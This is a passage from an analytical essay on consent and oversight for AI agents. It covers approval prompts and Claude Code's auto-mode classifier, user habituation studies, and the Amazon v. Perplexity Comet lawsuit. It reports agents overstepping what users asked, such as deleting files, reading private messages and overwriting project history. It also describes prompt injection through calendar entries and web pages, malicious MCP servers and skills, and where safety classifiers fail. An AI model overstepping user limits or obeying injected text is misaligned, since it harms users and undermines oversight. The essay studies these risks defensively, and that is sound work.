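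Chrome can detect some changes of this kind in browser extensions. If an update needs permissions that require a new warning, Chrome turns the extension off until the user accepts them. This works because extensions have to declare their permissions. A local MCP server has all the permissions of the user's account from the start, so it never needs more.

Agent skills have a similar gap. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that shows an agent how to do a task. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes installation as copying the folder to where the agent looks for skills, with no further approval from the user. A skill can list tools that the agent may use without asking, but the list is optional and doesn't have to cover everything the skill might do. An application therefore has no full declaration to compare a later version against.

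The fingerprints that Immersive Labs proposes would catch a change to a settings file, but not a change to the program the file runs. The company describes a settings file that only downloads a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the file's fingerprint.

### What people understand when they install

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether phone users noticed and understood the permissions they granted to apps. Android then showed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user could accept them all or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. A minority, though, noticed the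 warnings and understood them reasonably well. For most users, disclosure alone had not produced understanding, even though Android's list was more specific than Claude Code's current trust dialog.

Users of coding agents know more about software than most phone owners, but their understanding also seems incomplete. Most participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* felt they understood what their agents produced, but doubted they could see the agents' individual decisions. Only 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, and the real share could be lower, since people may overestimate their own care. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes turned the prompts off.

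*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) tested more directly how people choose tools. Its researchers built an imitation of a website that lists MCP servers and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent from the 13 listed, without telling them that some were malicious. The two participants who knew nothing about MCP beforehand identified none of the malicious servers, although two people are too few to show much.

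The decision to install a tool also matters more when the user has no later chance to refuse a particular call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 77.2% of the applications it examined let users turn servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% held each tool call until the user approved it. In many of the rest, the user may have no such chance.

### What vendors can say in reply

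One reply is that these products are for experts. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can read a settings file and know what a command does. Their expertise justifies shorter explanations, but they still need to know there is something to check. The reply is much weaker for Claude Desktop Extensions, which Anthropic designed so that people wouldn't have to edit settings files.

Vendors can also argue that longer warnings don't help because nobody reads them. Delimarsky admits that users may approve malicious commands even after seeing them in full. Model Context Protocol warns that people turn down dialogs that ask for too many permissions, so more detail can drive them away from safe tools. The vendors' argument has some merit, and Utevsky thinks developers click through such dialogs dozens of times a week.

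But this reply also weakens the consent argument. If a vendor knows that people accept its dialog without reading it, their acceptance isn't good evidence that they agreed to everything it allows. The vendor would do better to rely on protections that work even if people don't read the dialog, such as leaving a project's servers off until someone asks for them, or running them in a sandbox.

Utevsky recommends a protection of this kind, in which only the user's personal settings or her employer could approve a project's servers, and the project's own files no longer could. This would be somewhat less convenient for teams. Anthropic lets projects include a list of servers so that everyone working on them gets the same tools, and under Utevsky's proposal each member would have to approve the servers once.

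The last reply is that no vendor can inspect everything its users might install. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites a count of 238,180 different agent skills by March 2026. An automated scan of 31,132 skills found signs of malicious intent in about 1 in 20. Another study ran skills to see what they did and confirmed 157 as malicious. The gap between these results shows that malicious skills are hard even to count. Existing checks are also weak, since OX Security got a harmless test version of a malicious server into 9 of the 11 MCP catalogues it tried.

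Anthropic can't reasonably be expected to vet every repository a programmer might download, but in TrustFall it could have told the user that a program was about to start without knowing whether the server was malicious. Claude Code was starting the program, and an earlier version of its dialog had included the warning.

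## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

An approval prompt, unlike a trust dialog, comes after the agent has picked an action. Suppose the agent in (d), told to "take care of it", stops and shows the user the two commands from the calendar entry before running them. She sees the same text she would have typed herself in (a). She can refuse, and if she approves, it seems fair to call the commands hers. That judgment depends on what the prompt showed her and whether she had a realistic chance to read it.

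### How approval works in Claude Code

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent starts with permission only to read. It runs a built-in set of harmless commands, such as listing files, without prompting the user. It prompts the user before it edits a file, runs tests or executes most other commands, and the user can refuse, approve the action once, or allow it from then on. The user can also write standing rules. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, an ask rule always produces one, and a deny rule blocks the command. Anthropic notes that a deny rule matches a command as written, so a rule against one download program does not block others. A setting that Anthropic calls bypassing permissions turns the prompts off.

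Most people no longer start in manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August, unless the user had chosen another default. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. A classifier reviews most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and injected text in a web page or calendar entry doesn't reach it directly. The classifier first makes a quick judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length about any action it flagged.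 When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

One default rule blocks running code cloned from outside repositories, which the calendar entry in (d) called for. The classifier also has to judge what the user authorised. Anthropic instructs it that "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

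In auto mode, the user has not approved most individual actions. She has at most accepted the mode, which many users got by default. The argument that approval makes an action hers applies only to the actions she was asked to approve.

### What a prompt leaves out

An approval prompt typically shows a command. To judge it, the user needs to know what it will change, whether she can undo that, whether it serves her request, and whose idea it was. The command may reveal none of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. In 31 of the reports, the user had approved something the prompt did not explain well enough to judge. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking.

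Harm can also come from a series of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose an agent exports a list of customers, compresses the file, and copies it to a folder that happens to be public. Each of the three approval prompts could look harmless, and the user would have to remember the first to see what is wrong with the third.

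Many users don't read permission requests carefully. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the practitioners said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at riskier requests, meaning those to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

### How often people catch a bad action

Anthropic says that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though it earlier reported 93%. It takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and contrasts it with the 39% of Claude's plans that users reject. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and we should expect a high approval rate if nearly all the requests are harmless.

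The approval rate shows little about how well someone reviews an agent's actions. Suppose a programmer gets 25,000 prompts a year, about 100 every working day, and 25 of them are for harmful actions. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 25 and approve the rest, for an approval rate of 99.9%. If the programmer instead reads one prompt in ten with care, stops the harmful actions among those, and approves everything else, she stops about 2.5 harmful actions and her approval rate is 99.99%. The rates are almost the same, although the perfect reviewer stops ten times as many harmful actions. Reading every prompt, at half a minute each, would take her more than 200 hours a year, or about eight hours for each harmful action found.

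Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to the actions they approve by planting a dangerous one. It paid 1,053 testers to work on code in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 137 of the 143 that testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

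Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, and people may well be more careful with their own files. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline within a session, because testers who saw the command late had no less at stake than those who saw it early. The decline also fits older research on attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites Mackworth's finding that people's vigilance drops during long monitoring, and the "cry-wolf effect", in which repeated false alarms make people respond less to real ones.

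People without a software background do better in a short test, but still approve many actions that overreach. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven on average. Some of them probably wanted what they approved. Thirty let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages.

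A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether an agent's work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect that passed the checks supplied with the task. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded. A visible failure seemed to sharpen their attention only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between, though this difference could be misleading because there were so few cases.

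People also seem to check agents less over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who regularly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they left fewer comments on the code. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues concede that the agents may have improved, which would make some of the change sensible.

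Supervision still helps in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight web tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Each page contained a manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. People supervising the agent avoided the manipulation more often than those doing the same task alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in 4 and less often in 2. But supervisors reported noticing fewer of the manipulations, and often avoided them by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A person who approves a purchase without seeing the other options has agreed to buy the item but hasn't chosen it over the others, as she would have if she had shopped by herself.

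### Whether a careless yes transfers responsibility

There are good reasons to hold the approving user responsible. She could have stopped the action by pressing one key, and she knew better than anyone what she wanted. She also decided how much work to give the agent, so if that led to a hundred prompts a day, she can't complain that there were too many to read. If approving an action carried no responsibility, she could approve everything without checking it and deny responsibility for whatever went wrong.

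Madeleine Elish, who studies how people and automated systems work together, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the danger in this argument. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A user who approves an agent's actions could end up in this position, because the vendor decides how often the agent asks and what the prompt says, but the user gets the blame for approving the one request in a thousand she should have refused.

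The comparison is not exact, because the user's refusal does stop the action. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of 30 experts, lists what a person needs to oversee an agent effectively: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for raising problems. A user at an approval prompt has the power and the authority but often lacks the information.

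How much an approval proves therefore depends on the prompt. If a programmer approved `rm -r ~/Documents`, which deletes her documents folder, she can hardly say that nobody told her. If she approved `python3 setup.py` in a project she had just downloaded, she accepted the risk of running an unknown program. That may have been careless, but she didn't decide to have her documents deleted, even if the program deleted them.

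Defenders of the argument can answer that people are bound by what they sign, even if they sign it carelessly. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print of an order form for a cigarette machine, although she had signed it without reading it. Without this rule, contracts would be hard to rely on, because anyone could later claim not to have read what they signed.

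*L'Estrange* shows that someone can be bound by terms she never considered, which may be a good reason to make a user bear some losses, though the legal effect of the user's approval is a separate question. But the café owner had all the terms in front of her, while the prompt for `setup.py` leaves out what the program does. The seller also could not tell whether she had read the form, whereas Anthropic has published the finding that most testers approved a plainly dangerous prompt. Approvals, like answers to the trust dialog, are therefore weak evidence that a user considered the question. The court also made an exception for signatures obtained by fraud or misrepresentation, and an agent that has followed injected text may describe a harmful command as routine.

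### Fewer prompts

One remedy is to ask only about serious actions. In the invented example, suppose software picked out the 2,500 riskiest prompts, including 20 of the 25 harmful ones. The programmer could then stop 20 harmful actions with the same amount of reading that had stopped 2.5. Each approval would also be better evidence of what she wanted, because she would have had time to think about it.

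Yan compared three ways of deciding which actions to put to the user:

| Who decided what to ask | Prompts per person | Share of the seven unrequested actions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the user saw every action | 18 | 40.3% |
| A model passed on the actions it doubted | 10 | 46.1% |
| The user, by rules set beforehand | about 11 | 60.4% |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions on to people for approval, yet they refused no more of them than when they saw all 18 prompts. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, so cutting them to 10 made little difference. Better wording alone can't solve the problem either. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts make an action's consequences and reversibility clearer, but Yan's prompts already described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved.

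Claude Code's auto mode goes furthest in this direction. In Anthropic's tests, its classifier stops more dangerous commands than people do. This protects users, but the classifier only predicts what they would have agreed to, so its approval isn't their consent. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that the classifier may be worse than manual approval for someone who carefully reviews every action.

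### A password or fingerprint instead of a yes

For an action with serious consequences, the application could require the user to enter a password or touch a fingerprint reader. This shows that a person approved the action, which matters when the agent controls the screen and could press "Allow" itself. It also interrupts users who have been clicking "Allow" out of habit.

But a fingerprint doesn't show that she understood the question, and if the application required one a hundred times a day, she would presumably give it as automatically as a click. European payment rules partly deal with this by requiring the bank to show the customer the amount and payee of an online payment, and to issue an authorisation code that works only for that amount and payee. The same rules would prevent an agent from getting approval for one payment and making another. They would be harder to apply to a shell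 command, which has no equivalent of an amount and a payee.

### Limits set beforehand

The user can also decide before the work starts, when she has time to consider what she would never allow. Yan's third group did this, with rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to the moment they had been trying to avoid. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. (Yan put some later recruits straight into this group, so the comparison with the other two is not fully random.)

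Experienced users may make the opposite mistake. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. A user who writes such a rule to stop the prompts for her own test scripts has also approved `python3 setup.py` in every project she later downloads. Auto mode ignores these rules for that reason.

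A limit on effects avoids this problem. A sandbox that keeps the agent inside one folder, or a token that can spend no more than $40, works the same way whatever the command is and however tired the user is. She can also understand such a limit without reading code, so her agreement to it is better informed than most of her approvals would be. However, she has agreed only in general terms to what the agent does within the limit, so it could still buy the poor kettle for $39.

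## Who accesses a website when an agent does the browsing

A shop may not want a user's AI agent in its store, even if she approves every purchase and sets a spending limit. Amazon objects to Perplexity's Comet, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. The statute applies to whoever does the accessing, but it isn't obvious who that is when a user asks for a kettle, a model on Perplexity's servers chooses the clicks, and a browser on the user's computer sends the requests. In August 2026, a federal appeals court concluded that the user was accessing the site, at least on the evidence it had about how Comet worked.

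### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does. Its agent, the Assistant, is optional. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, the user switches it on by clicking a tab in the corner of the window. If she then asks for a kettle, the following happens:

1. Her browser requests a page from Amazon under her login and displays it.
2. The Assistant captures the page, as a screenshot or as its underlying code, and sends the copy to Perplexity's servers.
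3. The model chooses the next step, and Perplexity's servers send it back as an instruction, such as to click on a particular kettle.
4. The Assistant clicks, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

These steps repeat until the task is done. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon's expert conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity", according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

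Every browser sends websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that says what kind of browser it is. Perplexity's browser, Comet, sends the same string as Chrome. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) recounts that Amazon wanted Perplexity to use a string that would show when a user had activated Comet's agent, and said it would use this information to block the agent. Perplexity declined. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Amazon then tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter before it sued.

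### What the two companies argue

In its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon says that Comet "covertly poses as a human customer" and that customers are at risk because criminals could hijack the agent through prompt injection. It also says that Comet spoils the personalised shopping experience Amazon has spent decades developing. For example, Amazon (2025) said in its cease-and-desist letter that Comet doesn't offer customers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon also objected in the letter that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

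Brave's demonstration on Comet showed that the security risk is real, but Rescorla doubts in Educated Guesswork that it explains the lawsuit. All browsers have security flaws, and some would let an attacker do just as much on Amazon. He wonders whether Amazon also worries about other browser makers that are slow to fix theirs. He thinks the shopping experience is a more likely motive. Amazon sells advertisers prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore. A customer who installs Comet and sends it to Amazon presumably prefers its way of shopping to Amazon's.

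Perplexity told the appeals court that an agent shopping at a user's direction acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). The company compared the Assistant to browser autofill. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions for navigating the store. Amazon has the stronger argument on this comparison, because autofill only enters details the customer has saved, such as her address, and doesn't choose which kettle to buy.

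In its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the digital rights group EFF urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported the brief. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject that reading. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon, arguing that news organisations can't stay in business online unless they can control access to their content.

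### The March injunction and *Power Ventures*

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' accounts while the lawsuit continued. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law but thought the question was close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

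Her main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's accounts on different social networks. Facebook users had given it their logins, and it caused messages to be sent on Facebook. It carried on after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the Ninth Circuit as ruling that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their credentials, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized access. So Power Ventures needed permission from both the user and the platform, whereas Perplexity had only the user's.

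Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in the CFAA, proposes a different rule for shared passwords in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026). Under his rule, someone who logs in with a user's credentials has her authorization if and only if he acts as her agent. Kerr compares this to a man who gives an employee his house key so that the employee can feed his pets. The employee may enter for that purpose, but not to hold a party. Comet could likewise use a customer's login to buy the kettle she asked for, but not to collect prices for Perplexity's own use. Kerr's rule is similar to the argument that an agent inherits its user's entitlements, but it leaves the platform less room to object.

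Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it within days while it considered Perplexity's appeal. At the hearing in June, the judges were unsure how to describe what Comet does. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said much depended on the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

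### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On 4 August 2026, the three judges unanimously set the injunction aside. To win under the CFAA, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers, that it had no authorization or exceeded it, that it obtained information, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access.

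Following the Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the court defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it, such as a folder. It then found that Perplexity itself does not communicate with Amazon's servers. The user's browser fetches the page, and Perplexity receives only what the Assistant captures from her screen. According to EFF, the judges wrote that its brief "articulates the nature of the system most clearly".

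The remaining question was whether Perplexity enters Amazon's computers through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court took this to mean a person. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it is. On this reading, the user accesses Amazon with the tool's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the court held that these activities "by themselves" do not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

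This is the weakest part of the opinion. The court cited a definition of "whoever" that includes corporations and companies (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), so the word excludes the Assistant but not Perplexity. A burglar who opens a window with a crowbar has still entered the house, even though the crowbar isn't a person. Calling the Assistant a tool also doesn't settle whether it is the user's tool or Perplexity's. The court acknowledged that the Assistant relies on both "direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). From that description, one could just as well conclude that the user and Perplexity accessed Amazon together.

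The court supported its choice with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule applies here because the CFAA uses the same words for crimes and private lawsuits. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, a customer who asked it to buy a kettle might be committing a crime by helping it. The judges doubted that Congress had intended this in a law against hacking. This argument is stronger than the one about "whoever" because it gives a reason to prefer the narrower reading even if "access" could cover both parties.

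Amazon had also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which is broader because it covers "causing to be accessed" as well as accessing. The court held that the user was again the person causing the access, although the phrase seems to describe a company whose servers send the click commands. The court also found weak evidence that Amazon would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, reasoning that if the Assistant made shopping worse, users would blame the Assistant because they had chosen it. It added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

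The judges also had to address earlier cases. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorization and assumed, without much discussion, that the company had accessed Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found that a browser extension passively collecting data Meta had already sent to users did not amount to access by the extension's maker. The Ninth Circuit recognised that the Assistant does more than the extension, but neither connected its maker's servers to the website's.

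The court limited its ruling to "access" in the two statutes and to the evidence about this Assistant. It wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that Perplexity might still be liable on other grounds, such as tort. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site. The court also did not need to decide whether any access by Perplexity would be unauthorized under *Power Ventures*.

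If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, a CFAA claim against her would probably fail while her account remains open. Under *Van Buren*, people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they use permitted information for an improper purpose. Her own basket and order history are open to her. But the court said in a footnote that Amazon could regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon could close her account or bring a contract claim against her for using Comet.

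### If the browser ran on Perplexity's servers

Suppose Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and streamed the display to the user's screen. She would log in and ask for the same kettle, the same model would choose the same clicks, and Amazon would receive the same order, but the requests would now come from Perplexity's computers. The court's finding that Perplexity doesn't communicate directly with Amazon would no longer hold, and Perplexity would probably be accessing Amazon's servers. Since Amazon has told it to stay away, Perplexity could then lose under *Power Ventures*.

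The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. It seems odd that liability should depend on whose system connects to the site, because the user has asked for the same thing and Amazon has the same reasons to object either way. Security is one relevant difference, though. If the vendor ran everyone's browser, its servers would also hold everyone's logins, and one break-in could expose them all.

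Amazon argued that it doesn't matter where the browser runs. At the hearing, its lawyer said that the shopping would stop if the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer were cut, so the user couldn't be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the user's machine. The agent could then shop without that connection, and Amazon would object about as much.

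But the same essay gives an example that counts against the court's approach. A vendor could use the browser on a user's computer to relay its own requests, unrelated to anything the user asked for. The traffic would come from the user's machine, yet most engineers would say the vendor was accessing the site. An agentic browser makes this easy because it already carries out commands from the vendor's servers.

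The first row of this table is what the court held, and the others are inferences from its reasoning:

| Arrangement | Computer that contacts the shop | Whose purpose the steps serve | Who probably accesses the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, as the court described it | The user's | The user's | The user |
| Browser and model both on the user's computer | The user's | The user's | The user |
| Browser on the vendor's servers | The vendor's | The user's | The vendor, perhaps together with the user |
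| Vendor relays its own requests through the user's browser | The user's | The vendor's | The vendor, if the court considers who is in control |

Where the browser runs therefore can't be the whole test. Kerr's rule would instead sort these cases by purpose, so a vendor would have the user's authorization in the first three but not in the last. This better explains why anyone cares who is using an account. But it is harder to apply because a shop can't see whose purpose a request serves, and one visit can serve both the user and the vendor, as when an agent buys the user's kettle while also recording prices for its vendor.

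An agent may even access a website for a stranger's purpose. In Brave's demonstration, the requests to Gmail came from the user's own browser, but she didn't intend them, and the CFAA requires intent. The attacker who planted the hostile text is the natural one to hold responsible, because he used the Assistant on her computer as his tool. The statute can therefore apply to someone whose own machine never contacted the site.

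### Video recorders and concert tickets

Courts have previously had to decide who performed an automated act. Eric Goldman, a law professor who also commented on the ruling, recalls a copyright case over Cablevision's remote video recorder. Customers chose which television programmes to record, and the company's equipment stored the copies. The court held that the customers had made the copies because they had pressed the button. On that reasoning, a user might be the one accessing Amazon even if the browser ran on Perplexity's servers.

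The comparison with Cablevision is closest when the user decides exactly what the machine will do. A Cablevision customer picked the programme, much as the user in (c) named both commands, but a Comet user who asks for "a good kettle" leaves the choice of product to the model. The legal question is also different, since copying a programme doesn't require entering anyone else's computer.

Goldman's second comparison is less helpful to Perplexity. In 2007, Ticketmaster sued RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, which he calls murky, the brokers ran the software but RMG kept helping them, for instance by passing their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. If only the person operating a tool accesses the site, perhaps Ticketmaster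 should have sued only the brokers.

The two cases can be reconciled, because RMG's relays carried requests to Ticketmaster, whereas Perplexity's servers send nothing to Amazon. RMG also gave its customers an advantage over other buyers that no one could have gained by hand, while a Comet user buying a kettle gets no such advantage. But both companies made it harder for the site to tell what it was dealing with. Goldman expects courts to look closely at everything a vendor does to help its users, and to hold it responsible once that help exceeds a limit nobody has yet defined. He says this could make all three rulings consistent, but would lead to unpredictable results and expensive lawsuits.

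### What has happened since the ruling

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, and argued that the ruling took away website owners' control over who enters their sites. The court refused on 10 September.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that the activity of Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's, it would supply the link that the appeals court found missing.

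Eslinger (2026) reported from a hearing on 20 November that the judge thought at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. This would fit the appeals court's reasoning, because an employee who uses Comet on Amazon as part of her job is a user who works for Perplexity, and "whoever" can include a company. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported that the judge had dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

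The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't automatically cover the phone and tablet versions, because it rested on evidence about a browser that sends its own requests from the user's machine. If the iPhone assistant works the same way, Perplexity can make the same defence. If some of the browsing happens on Perplexity's servers, the situation is closer to the third row of the table, and Amazon's case is much stronger. Allowing a claim to proceed at this stage means only that the facts Amazon alleges could support it if they are true.

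Amazon can also block an agent without a lawsuit. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage but can't see them.

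The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't stop Amazon from doing this. The court held that Perplexity probably doesn't commit computer fraud when its users shop with Comet, but that doesn't oblige Amazon to serve them. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a company that sells Amazon's goods through its own app, but less fair if the user has an Amazon account and could place the order herself, since she is more like a diner who sends a friend to collect her meal.

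### Whether a browser works for the user or the site

Engineers have long called a browser a "user agent" because it acts on behalf of the person using it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, tells designers in its principles to "always put user needs above all" when interests conflict. The Internet Architecture Board's RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, takes a similar view. Educated Guesswork, which cites both, explains that people can enlarge a site's text, translate it, block its advertising or have a screen reader speak it aloud without asking the site's owner. On this view, an agent that shops for the user is another browser feature.

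Rescorla warns that Amazon's argument would apply well beyond agents. A news site could forbid ad blockers in its terms of use and then sue Brave, whose browser has one built in, for failing to identify itself. Brave would be liable for a choice its users made.

This is a good reason not to let websites dictate people's software through an anti-hacking law. But the W3C's principles and RFC 8890 guide people who write technical standards, and they don't give anyone a legal right to use a shop. An agent also does more than change how a page looks, because it places orders and sends much of what it sees to its vendor. If user needs come first, the browser must also be loyal to its user. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that Comet sent Perplexity the full addresses of pages people visited, even when they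 had turned off a browsing history setting and had not opened the Assistant. No court has ruled on this, but if it is true, Perplexity can hardly rely on a tradition that puts the user first.

Besides server costs and fraud, a site owner may have to deal with visitors who want to copy her site in bulk. Google is suing SerpApi, a company that collects search results for its customers, and alleges that SerpApi advises them to send false user-agent strings to avoid blocks. Goldman accepts that owners must be able to block hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more power than this requires. If every site could make its preferences legally binding, ordinary people would have to check each site's terms before visiting.

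### Whether agents must identify themselves

The two views lead to opposite answers about whether agents must identify themselves. If a site's owner has the right to refuse agents, they must, because otherwise she has to guess which visitors are agents, and may miss some agents and turn away some people. If the user has the right to choose her software, she doesn't have to tell the site about her agent, just as a blind customer doesn't have to tell it about her screen reader. The site could also use that information against her. Amazon wanted Comet's agent to identify itself so that Amazon could block it.

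Existing practice gives little support to a strict duty of accurate identification. Browser makers have disguised their products for decades because many sites check the user-agent string and give unfamiliar browsers a worse version of the page. Chrome's own string contains the words "Mozilla" and "Safari". Vivaldi, a smaller browser built on the same software as Chrome, mostly sends Chrome's string, and Brave often does something similar. Amazon's accusation that Comet "falsely identifies" itself is accurate, but by that standard these other browsers do too.

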